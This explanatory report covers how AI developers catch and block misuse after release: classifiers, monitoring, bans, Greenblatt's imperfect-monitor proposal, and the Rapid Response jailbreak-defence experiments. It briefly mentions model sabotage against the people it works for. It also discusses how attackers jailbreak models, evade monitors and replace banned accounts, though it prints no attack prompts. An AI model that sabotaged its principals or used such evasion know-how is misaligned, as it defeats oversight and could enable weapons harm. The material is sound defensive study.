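# Deployment safeguards for AI models: catching misuse after release and using it to block harm

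## What deployment safeguards are and how misuse is caught after release

Deployment safeguards are the measures an AI developer uses to prevent, detect and respond to harm from a released model. Most are aimed at misuse, where a person breaks the developer's rules by using the model to cause harm, such as by writing malware or getting help with a weapon. Newer safeguards are aimed at sabotage, where the model itself acts against the people it works for without being asked to. The measures range from software that screens each message to investigations of what a group of accounts has been doing.

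Developers could in principle remove the danger earlier by keeping hazardous material out of the training data, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says this approach has limits. Much of biology is dual-use research, meaning its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The knowledge of pathogens that lets a model assist with vaccines could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Removing all of it would take away much of what makes the model useful to scientists and doctors. A model can also assemble a dangerous answer from pieces of training data that each look harmless. The Forum says developers have therefore relied more heavily on measures that operate after release.

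### One request, from refusal to ban

A user might ask a hosted model, one that runs on servers the developer controls, how to make a virus spread more easily between people.

The first safeguard is the model's own training. Before release, the developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline, and rewards it for answers that human raters prefer or that fit a set of written principles. The model then usually refuses harmful requests. But this training changes how the model responds without removing the underlying knowledge, so some inputs can still get it to help. An input designed to do this is called a jailbreak, and developers patch jailbreaks as they find them. If they train the model to refuse too readily, it starts declining ordinary medical questions.

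Developers surround the model with classifiers, which are models that score a request, an answer or a whole exchange for how likely it is to be harmful. Some classifiers are language models. Others, called probes, are small, need little compute, and read the protected model's internal activity instead of its text. When a score passes a threshold set by the developer, the system stops the answer before or while it reaches the user. This is called real-time blocking. The user may still get a reply. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced the company's strongest models at the time, describes sending queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected these safeguards to trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests.

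Two numbers describe how well a classifier works. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both. Because nearly all use is harmless, even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day, a hundred of them dangerous, and its classifier has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It will flag 95 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in a thousand is real. Blocking every flagged conversation would interrupt about 100,000 harmless ones a day, and reviewing them all by hand would take a very large team.

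The developer may store a conversation regardless of how the classifiers respond to it. Software, and sometimes people, can then review stored conversations offline to find misuse that the real-time systems missed and identify weaknesses in the classifiers. Human reviewers are better than software at judging ambiguous cases, but they are slow, and users may not want strangers reading their conversations. At Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, authorised employees review flagged content when the automated classifier is not confident enough or the context is complex.

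If the review confirms misuse, the developer warns the user, restricts what the account can do or bans it (account enforcement). In severe cases, the developer may also go to the police.

Some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the developer does not keep their conversations. Real-time classifiers can still screen these customers' requests, but little is left to review afterwards. Anthropic has narrowed this gap for Fable, its strongest generally available model, by requiring every user to allow 30 days of data retention, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

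### Stopping an answer and spotting a pattern

Real-time blocking can stop harmful information before it reaches a user, even one the developer knows nothing about. It is much weaker against questions that are harmless individually but worrying as a series. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) explains that, in biology, filters can miss a person who spreads a project over many innocent-looking requests or several accounts. Monitoring users' behaviour over time can identify that person "even if individual prompts don't trigger input filters".

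By the time a reviewer sees the pattern, the model has already given its answers, which leaves only acting against the user and strengthening the defences. Suspicious patterns are also hard to define. A virologist asks many repeated questions on sensitive subjects in an ordinary working week, and the Forum lists the flagging of benign research as one of the main difficulties.

Developers can apply real-time blocking and monitoring to different models. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes real-time classifiers that blocked a narrow class of information. The company used them only where it could not rule out that a model could help weapon makers, which at the time meant the Claude Opus 4 family. Its Safeguards team monitored every model for signs of misuse.

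### What investigators do with a flag

Larger developers employ threat intelligence teams to investigate who is misusing a service, how, and with what effect. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps in the team's work: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, and share.

Detection produces a lead, which may come from Anthropic's own tools, including its classifiers, from the staff who enforce its rules, from partners in the intelligence field, or from public sources. Investigators then review the activity to establish what the person was trying to do and how. Attribution identifies the person or group responsible, where the evidence allows. Disruption means banning the accounts. A ban alone has a limited effect because the person can try to open another account or go to a different company.

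In the strengthening step, the team uses its findings to improve classifiers, policies and product safeguards, so that they work better against the next person who tries something similar. In the sharing step, Anthropic passes what it has learned to governments, threat intelligence partners and the public when relevant, so that the benefit extends beyond one company. The outline has no figures for how long any of this takes, which matters because a suspicious account can keep getting answers until somebody restricts or closes it.

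### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test their safeguards before launch by hiring outside specialists to attack them, and some pay rewards to anyone who reports a working jailbreak. But testers have limited time, and people who want to get round the safeguards can keep trying for as long as the model is available. The Forum recommends tracking safeguards throughout deployment, since they can get worse as attackers develop new methods.

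For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with deliberately cautious safeguards. Within about three weeks, a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls, and Anthropic had brought the model back with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers only a technique Anthropic already knew about, and nobody can measure the rate for undiscovered techniques.

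After launch, the safeguards also flagged harmless requests. Mowshowitz described the range of biology questions that sent users to the weaker model as sometimes comically broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

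### Why it only works on hosted models

Every safeguard after refusal training depends on the model running on the developer's servers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can't see those users' requests, store their conversations or ban their accounts. A company that offers a downloaded model to its own customers can add classifiers and monitoring, but a person running the model at home can leave them out.

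Refusal training is part of a model's weights, but it is easy to remove. The Forum cites research in which further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, quickly undid it. Anthropic counts protection against theft of its weights among its safeguards for weapons risks because a thief would have the model without the classifiers.

The Forum concludes in its taxonomy that safeguards on hosted models may eventually become obsolete. As models get cheaper to train, other developers will build equally capable ones, and some may release them without safeguards. The Forum therefore also wants defences outside AI, such as controls on the supply chain for biological materials.

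### Why biological and chemical weapons get the strictest treatment

Fraud and hacking are far more common than attempts to build a biological weapon, but Anthropic gives two reasons for prioritizing biology. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, which most weapons cannot do. Some of the practical obstacles to building a biological weapon have also shrunk, because synthetic DNA has become cheaper and standard laboratory kits are easy to buy. An AI model could reduce the remaining obstacle, lack of know-how, by sorting good information from bad and helping a person who gets stuck halfway.

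The main dispute is whether a lack of know-how is what prevents attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a survey of expert opinion from early 2026, quotes Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who counts fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in all of history. With so few cases, Batalis said, it is hard to tell whether knowledge is what stops people. The United States alone trains nearly 10,000 people to doctoral level in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and almost none of them carry out attacks. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, thinks the vast majority of what would reduce the risk has nothing to do with AI. These are good reasons to spend on other defences too, but weaker evidence that developers can relax, since the worry is about rare people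 who have the motive but lack the skill.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI think their models can do

The question developers try to answer before each release is how much uplift a model gives, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines as follows:

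- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2** concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing them.

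Anthropic finds it hard to judge with full confidence whether its strongest models have reached the CB-1 threshold, so it treats them as if they have, which it describes as a conservative choice. It therefore applies real-time classifiers, checks on who may be exempt, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, threat intelligence and rapid response plans. It considers the remaining catastrophic risk low but "still not negligible".

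Over the year, Anthropic has become less sure that its models fall below the CB-2 threshold. In June 2026 it put Mythos 5 below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it also put Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology troubleshooting test, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Biologists who tried to get weapons help from it gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means saving an expert meaningful time. Anthropic thought the model was limited by weak originality, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

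Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but asked what kind of higher score would have changed the verdict, and doubted that these methods would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. The objection is fair, because the published scores keep rising and the final decision still depends on a judgement about the remaining weaknesses.

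OpenAI took a similar position a year ago. In December 2025, it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices "create severe biological ...", according to Transformer.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has Anthropic's strictest safeguards, including strong ones for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos, an arrangement known as trusted access.

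### A trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory

Most evidence of uplift comes from written tasks. Anthropic, for example, gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with access to Claude 4 models produced much better plans than those with only the internet. A better plan may not lead to a weapon, however, because laboratory work depends partly on skills that are hard to put into words.

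Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

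The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Other results slightly favored the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62.

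So the trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from those models but poor evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do, and did not require participants to join the separate tasks into one continuous project.

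The larger limit is that the participants used models from mid-2025. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back through the participants' transcripts and notebooks to see what had gone wrong in the DNA task, which required choosing the right pieces before doing any handwork. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 people succeeded at the task. The success rate of the handwork itself could therefore be as high as 41%, which makes missing hand skills a less complete explanation than the headline result suggests.

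Bad advice from the earlier models was part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. They based this prediction on transcripts, and testing it would require another laboratory trial with novices using current models.

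## A 2024 proposal: catching bioweapon builders with imperfect monitors

In January 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued that a developer could stop people from building biological weapons with its model even if they could still jailbreak it. He made the case in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, with contributions from his colleague Buck Shlegeris. Researchers had spent about ten years trying to make AI models resist inputs designed to fool them, and progress had been slow. Greenblatt thought a developer could manage without a breakthrough because someone building a weapon would have to ask many questions, and the developer would only need to catch one of them to ban the person and call the police.

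Greenblatt had in mind a small group of people who are not top experts and who would get stuck without help, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo perhaps did. He assumed that a model would help them by giving the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, over hundreds or possibly thousands of queries. Most of the plan depends on this assumption, but he said he was not a biosecurity expert and did not know whether it was right.

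### A separate service for biology

The developer would start by removing biology, especially synthetic biology and virology, from the training data of its ordinary model and checking that the model knew little about these subjects. An attacker who jailbroke the model would then learn very little biology from it. For scientists who need help with biology, the developer would train a second version on the removed material and offer it as a separate service.

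Customers of the biology service would have to prove who they were, for example with a passport. This would make it hard to hold several accounts and let the authorities prosecute anyone who tried to build a weapon. The service might cost five times as much as the ordinary one, which would discourage unnecessary use and pay for the monitoring. The developer would also train the model to refuse weapons questions, but Greenblatt did not rely much on this.

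Greenblatt proposed scoring queries and answers with a varied set of classifiers, so that an input that fooled one would be less likely to fool the rest. Some could be built on weaker models and others on stronger ones. Some could be given only the question or only the answer, and others a paraphrase or a version with parts removed at random. Hiding text from a classifier makes it harder to fool but less accurate. To save money, the developer could run a random selection of the classifiers on each query. The classifiers might also be given a customer's earlier queries and stated reasons for wanting access, and they would check for attempted jailbreaks as well as weapons questions.

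Human experts would then read the most suspicious queries, perhaps 1% of the total, along with some chosen at random. If they found evidence of weapons work, the developer would ban the customer permanently, refer the case to the FBI and consider suing for breach of contract. It might also temporarily ban the customer's close associates. An attempted jailbreak would be enough for a ban.

Bans also protect the monitors, because people often find jailbreaks by trial and error, and a customer who loses access after a few attempts can't try many. Greenblatt treated refusing suspicious queries on the spot as optional, because an attacker can learn something from each refusal about what the monitors notice. He suggested pausing access for customers with many flagged queries awaiting review, to limit the answers an attacker could collect before the review.

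Before relying on these safeguards, the developer would have several outside or internal groups, known as red teams, try to defeat them on its behalf. These teams would include experts in both biology and language models. They would know the general design but not necessarily the details, and could practise on a copy they had built themselves. The safeguards would pass if no team could get through about 50 varied weapons queries without a very high chance of being caught.

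### Why a 5% detection rate could be enough

Suppose the monitors catch each harmful query independently with probability p. The chance of catching at least one of n queries is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. In Greenblatt's example, the monitors catch 5% of a competent attacker's queries, and the attacker needs 100 answers. The chance of at least one catch is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. On average, the first catch comes at the 20th query.

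The same formula gives the chance that the monitors will flag a harmless customer at least once. Greenblatt assumed a false positive rate of 0.1%, reasoning that the developer could afford to have people read one query in a thousand.

| Queries sent | Chance of catching an attacker (5% per query) | Chance of flagging a harmless customer (0.1% per query) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
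| 30 | 79% | 3% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% |
| 850 | over 99.9% | 57% |

The protection is much weaker against someone who needs only a few answers. Greenblatt acknowledged that 1 to 30 queries might be enough if the model supplied a few excellent ideas, or pointed to the ideal source as a far better search engine would. He doubted that this would help a weapon builder much, but said the disagreement might depend on whether it would.

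Large numbers of attackers are also a problem. If 200 people independently tried to build a weapon, on average about one would get all 100 answers without being caught, and there is about a 70% chance that at least one would. Greenblatt proposed a rule, fixed in advance, that if the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build weapons with the company's models, the developer would have to shut the service down or make the monitoring much more reliable. This would work well if the attackers came one after another, since the chance of missing any of the first four is about 2.3%. It would work less well if many began at once, or if the FBI did not tell the company what it was investigating.

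### What the false alarms cost

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a service that handles a million harmless queries a day would produce 1,000 false alarms daily. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, or roughly ten people working full time. An attacker who sent 20 queries a day would add about one real alarm to these.

Because so few alarms are real, banning everyone the monitors flag would mostly punish innocent people. Nearly one in ten harmless customers who sent 100 queries would lose access, and many would have good reason to move to a competitor with looser rules. Virologists would probably lose access most often. A flag therefore has to lead to a review. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* similarly states that encountering a block from its real-time safeguards "does not by itself indicate a violation".

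Greenblatt first made his argument in reply to Aidan O'Gara, who had called for more research on making models resist jailbreaks. O'Gara liked the overall plan but thought that unreliable monitors would save little human labour. As a baseline, O'Gara estimated the cost of having people read every message on a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription. At 300 messages a month and 15 seconds each, this would cost $6.25 per user at wages of $5 an hour, or $18.75 at $15 an hour. Monitors that could reliably discard 99% of messages as safe would cut that cost by 99%. But attacks on automated detectors often succeeded in half or even all attempts, so O'Gara expected a developer using them to miss more misuse or to keep paying people to read many of the messages.

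Greenblatt replied that this was the wrong question, because the developer needs to catch only one of an attacker's many messages. He also doubted that the published success rates applied, since he expected that the attackers in those studies could keep trying and had not faced a varied set of monitors. O'Gara agreed about the study in question but said others had done about as well against models with several layers of defence. O'Gara thought the monitoring Greenblatt needed was probably achievable at the time, but worried that new attacks, particularly ones using images, could make it much harder. Greenblatt answered that some of the monitors could ignore images and read only the model's reply.

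Greenblatt was right about the labour. If people read a random 0.1% of queries, they would have a 9.5% chance of catching an attacker who sent 100. If monitors chose the same number of queries for people to read and flagged 5% of the attacker's, that chance would rise to 99.4%. But the monitors would have to be 50 times better than chance at finding queries that the attacker is trying to hide. If a new attack cut the detection rate to 0.5%, the chance of catching the attacker would fall to 39%, so O'Gara's worry about future attacks is still valid.

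### Whether the assumptions hold

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI averaged 23 prompts a day, or about 850 each over the sessions a typical participant attended, and few of them finished the core tasks. This fits Greenblatt's guess of hundreds or thousands. However, participants may have needed far fewer prompts than they sent. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (pieces of words), and heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Many questions about laboratory technique would also look innocent to any monitor, so only a small share of an attacker's 850 queries might have even a 5% chance of being caught.

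More capable models could reduce the number further. One reader of the post objected that a model better than any human expert might do serious damage in a handful of queries, and Greenblatt agreed. For narrow tools, such as a model that designs proteins, he hoped a person could check every request.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the arithmetic. An attacker who finds a way past the monitors will use it again, so a miss on one query makes a miss on the next more likely. In the extreme case, the monitors might flag every query from one attacker in 20 and none from the rest. The average detection rate would still be 5% per query, but the monitors would catch only 5% of attackers instead of 99.4%. Varied monitors and quick bans are meant to prevent this. Having auditors read a few random queries from every customer also helps, because a jailbreak can't affect which queries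 they pick. If a tenth of a customer's queries were harmful and an auditor read five at random, the chance of seeing at least one harmful query would be 41%.

The auditors also have to recognise harmful queries when they read them. If they recognised only half of those the monitors flagged, the effective detection rate would be 2.5%. The chance of catching an attacker over 100 queries would drop to 92%, and about 16 of 200 attackers would go undetected.

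Catching an attacker achieves little if they can return. At a 5% detection rate, the monitors would flag about five of an attacker's 100 queries. Someone who could open a new account after every ban would therefore lose about five accounts and still get all the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that a well-funded group can replace accounts easily. Three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. One reseller ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

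Those companies had far more money than a small group of plotters, and a passport check would make new accounts harder to get. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that people can pass identity checks with stolen identities, so referral to the police is the only part of the plan that could stop someone who has a supply of accounts.

### Measuring delay instead of certainty

Greenblatt's post contained no experiments, and he invited others to test whether the approach would work. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, later described how a hypothetical developer could test this. They asked how much extra time an attacker would need because of the safeguards and whether that would be enough to make the attacker give up.

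In the proposed method, red-team members try to get answers to a set of harmful requests while the developer records how long it takes. Constant bans would slow the test down, so the developer tells them when they would have been banned instead of actually banning them, and adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. A separate team works out this delay by trying to get past the identity checks.

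Suppose a person can make Q useful requests a day when there are no safeguards, and that getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days. Clymer and colleagues then assume that

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q),

where p is the chance of building the weapon after a given number of days, with or without safeguards. The attacker reaches the same chance of success, only later. For example, 300 requests at ten a day take 30 days. If the safeguards add 60 days, the attacker has the same chance after 90 days as they would otherwise have had after 30. The developer then estimates how long people are willing to keep trying, how many try each year and how much damage a success would do, which together give an expected harm per year.

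Clymer and colleagues' model handles replaced accounts better than Greenblatt's arithmetic because it counts a ban as a delay rather than the end of the attempt. Red teams also keep working after release, and the developer must fix the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk crosses a set limit. In one simulation, a jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, and the risk took three months to cross the limit, which left time for a repair within one month. The simulation's settings were examples, however, and Clymer and colleagues describe the numbers in their model as highly uncertain. They also say the argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause great harm, a gap Greenblatt also left open.

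### Why cybercrime needs a different plan

Greenblatt treated cybercrime separately because thousands or tens of thousands of people already work as paid hackers, so he expected a model that is not far better than they are to add to the damage mainly by making hacking cheaper. In biology, a few hundred answers might be unacceptable, but he estimated that limiting harmful cybercrime queries to 100,000 might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million.

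A developer can therefore miss many harmful queries and still limit the total harm. Misuse on that scale is also easy to notice. Reviewers who read a random one in 10,000 queries would expect to find about ten of those 100,000 harmful ones, enough to roughly estimate the total. The same sample would almost certainly miss a bioweapon builder who sent only 100 queries.

Other parts of the biology plan are harder to apply to hacking. A developer probably can't remove hacking skills from its main model, so there would be no separate service to guard. It also might not be able to demand passports from all its users, and bans would be weaker without them. Greenblatt proposed running cheap monitors on everything, using more expensive ones on suspicious queries and a random sample, and having people read perhaps the most suspicious 0.01%. If the estimated damage passed a threshold, the developer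 could start requiring identity checks. Greenblatt thought people should stop expecting privacy when they query powerful models, much as they don't expect it when they email a contractor.

Anthropic has since chosen to block some cyber requests individually. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes automatic blocks on Opus and Sonnet models for work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and for high-risk work that defenders also do, such as exploiting vulnerabilities. Blocking requests prevents more harm than estimating the total would, but it hinders legitimate security work, so Anthropic runs a verification programme for people who need an exemption from some of the blocks.

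### What developers have adopted

Monitoring, human review and bans are now ordinary practice at the largest developers, but identity checks have spread more slowly. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum still listed them as experimental or proposed. Anthropic now asks for a government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, but only for "a few use cases" (*Identity verification on Claude*).

The closest match to the separate biology service is GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that OpenAI offers only to organisations it has vetted. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained GPT-5.5 further on life-sciences data to make it, and taught it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI monitors its use, sends some high-risk activity to specialists and can withdraw access. It does not run automated monitors that block answers in real time, so, as in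 Greenblatt's plan, it relies mainly on detection and enforcement after admitting a customer. OpenAI opened the service to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026, and *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) says separate pricing would take effect in October.

However, OpenAI did not follow the first step in Greenblatt's plan, which was to leave the ordinary model weak at biology. Its ordinary model, GPT-5.5, scored 53.7% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, slightly above the specialist model's 51.2%, and OpenAI treats both as highly capable in biology. The general service therefore needs its own strong safeguards, which must cover a much larger number of unvetted users.

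## An experiment in blocking an attack after seeing one example of it

A developer that catches someone using a jailbreak can ban the account, but it also has an example of a jailbreak that works. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could use such examples to block later attacks. They retrained a classifier using one successful attack of each of six kinds. Further attacks of the same kinds then succeeded 99.6% less often, and altered versions that the classifier had never seen succeeded 93.6% less often.

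Most earlier research had tried to make models withstand every jailbreak from the start. Peng and colleagues, like Greenblatt, saw little sign that this would work soon, since people had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release. They proposed an alternative called rapid response, in which the developer accepts that some jailbreaks will succeed at first, watches for them, and adapts quickly enough to limit the harm.

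### Turning one attack into a thousand

The method starts after a jailbreak has worked. Human reviewers, or a classifier too slow to run during the conversation, find the harmful answer and pick out the message that produced it.

A language model then writes variants of that message by first summarising how the attack works and then using the same approach to ask for something else harmful. Peng and colleagues had it make 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack, some of which failed to reproduce the original approach. The variants matter because a classifier trained on only one message might learn to recognise its subject or wording and miss the approach behind it.

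Next, the developer uses the attacks and their variants to train its input classifier, which screens users' messages before they reach the model. Peng and colleagues used 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and variants and an equal number of harmless messages. Finally, they reset the classifier's threshold so that the system refused the same share of training messages as before. Without this step, the classifier could appear to improve by blocking more messages of every kind.

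### Six attacks, three models and five defences

To test the method, Peng and colleagues built a public benchmark, RapidResponseBench, from six published kinds of jailbreak. Some rewrite a request until it works, while others disguise it or spread it over several messages. The researchers ran all six on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. The first set supplied the examples to learn from. The second tested the method against the same attacks on new requests, and the third tested it against altered versions of the attacks. The third test is harder, and it is more realistic because attackers change an attack when it stops working.

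The defences protected OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small downloadable models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. All three used the same input classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2. Another language model judged whether each attack had produced a harmful answer.

| Defence | What it does with the examples | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Trains the input classifier on them | Best on both the same attacks and unseen variants |
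| Text patterns | Has a language model write search patterns that match them | Cut the same attacks more than 15-fold after one example of each, but did much worse on unseen variants |
| Similarity classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the text | Also lost much of its effect on unseen variants |
| Examples in the prompt | Shows the input classifier the five most similar known attacks | Lost less of its effect on unseen variants |
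| Added reminder | Adds text to the user's message reminding the model of its principles | Sometimes did better on unseen variants, but gained little from more generated examples |

Much of the best defence's success came from the generated variants. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on one example of each attack, repeated many times, 12% of attacks still succeeded across the two test sets. When they used 1,000 attempts at variants for each kind of attack instead, about 1.3% succeeded. The training sets were the same size, so the gain came from the variety of the examples. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants cut attack success by about 40%, a much smaller gain.

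All five defences made the system refuse more harmless messages, though the retrained classifier did so only slightly. Peng and colleagues measured this on WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT, after filtering out inappropriate content. They acknowledge that the classifier did well partly because it had also trained on harmless WildChat messages. A general collection like this probably contains few of the borderline questions that are most likely to cause false alarms, such as those a virologist might ask.

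### What the experiment leaves open

At a success rate of 1.3%, a persistent attacker could still succeed. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them would have about a 73% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Getting 100 harmful answers, the number in Greenblatt's example, would take about 7,700 attempts, which would give the monitors many chances to catch the attacker. But as with Greenblatt's arithmetic, attempts are not really independent, so the developer has to notice any version that works and repeat the process.

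Peng and colleagues used attacks prepared in advance, so nobody searched the retrained classifier for weaknesses. They warn that attackers who know how a developer adapts may be able to design attacks that evade those adaptations. The unseen attacks were also variants of familiar ones, so the results don't show how well the method would handle an entirely new kind of attack.

The requests were for general harmful help, such as committing identity theft or breaking into a network, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiment gives little direct evidence about detailed scientific questions put to today's models. The researchers also gave the defences attacks they already knew had worked, whereas a real developer first has to find successful attacks among millions of ordinary conversations.

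### Later tests on real attackers

Anthropic later tried the method on attacks against its own classifiers. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against weapons misuse, describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from outside testers. Anthropic split the prompts by date and trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

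This is better evidence than the original benchmark, because people wrote the attacks and the classifier was tested on later ones. However, both halves came from the same body of testing, so the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones. The false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions also rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, a problem that WildChat could have hidden. Anthropic thought it could reverse this increase by training on more examples of harmless advanced biology.

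Classifiers also get worse if nobody updates them. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month, and over the next nine months the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. In another comparison, retraining the detector every week on its own classifications, with no new human labels after the first month, cut the share it missed from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

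Weekly retraining works only while attacks change gradually, because a detector can't learn from an attack it misclassifies as harmless. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system to look for new jailbreaks. It combines a suspected jailbreak with questions known to be harmful and checks whether a model answers them. This system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, but it caught some new kinds that the retrained detector had missed. It could help a developer find the first example needed for rapid response, though the researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to avoid it.

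The improvement may be much smaller against opponents who keep adapting. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) tracked players who attacked one another using prompt injection, slipping instructions into text that a model reads. When a player who had suffered a successful attack changed their defences, the success rate of attacks from the same family against that player fell from 52% to 22%. The same families succeeded about 25% of the time against other players both before and after the change, so it seems to have fixed a particular weakness without making the player much safer than anyone else. Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, but the result is a reason not to expect a 99.6% reduction in practice.

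### How quickly a developer has to act

Peng and colleagues say rapid response can limit misuse only if the developer finds jailbreaks before malicious users can exploit them. Detection is easier if most people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm and use methods similar to those of malicious users. It also helps if people first try a jailbreak on something minor, such as making the model swear, because the developer may then notice it before anyone uses it for something dangerous.

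Detection can take much longer than the response. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without classifiers blocking biology answers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors had not used a jailbreak, but in both cases a quick fix depends on somebody noticing the problem.

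Once a developer has an example of an attack, training is the fast part of the response. In its 2025 test, Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, but said that putting it into service could take days. It expected to make many repairs within one to ten days, and to need weeks or months for attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness. *Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (2026) describes a detector that uses a database of known attacks, so a developer can add a new attack without any retraining.

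In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had fixed all the jailbreaks it knew about except the most recent, but that the ones it had found privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It has since drafted a five-level severity scale for cyber jailbreaks to help developers and governments judge which are most serious. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and use. The rating may also go up if there is no near-term fix.

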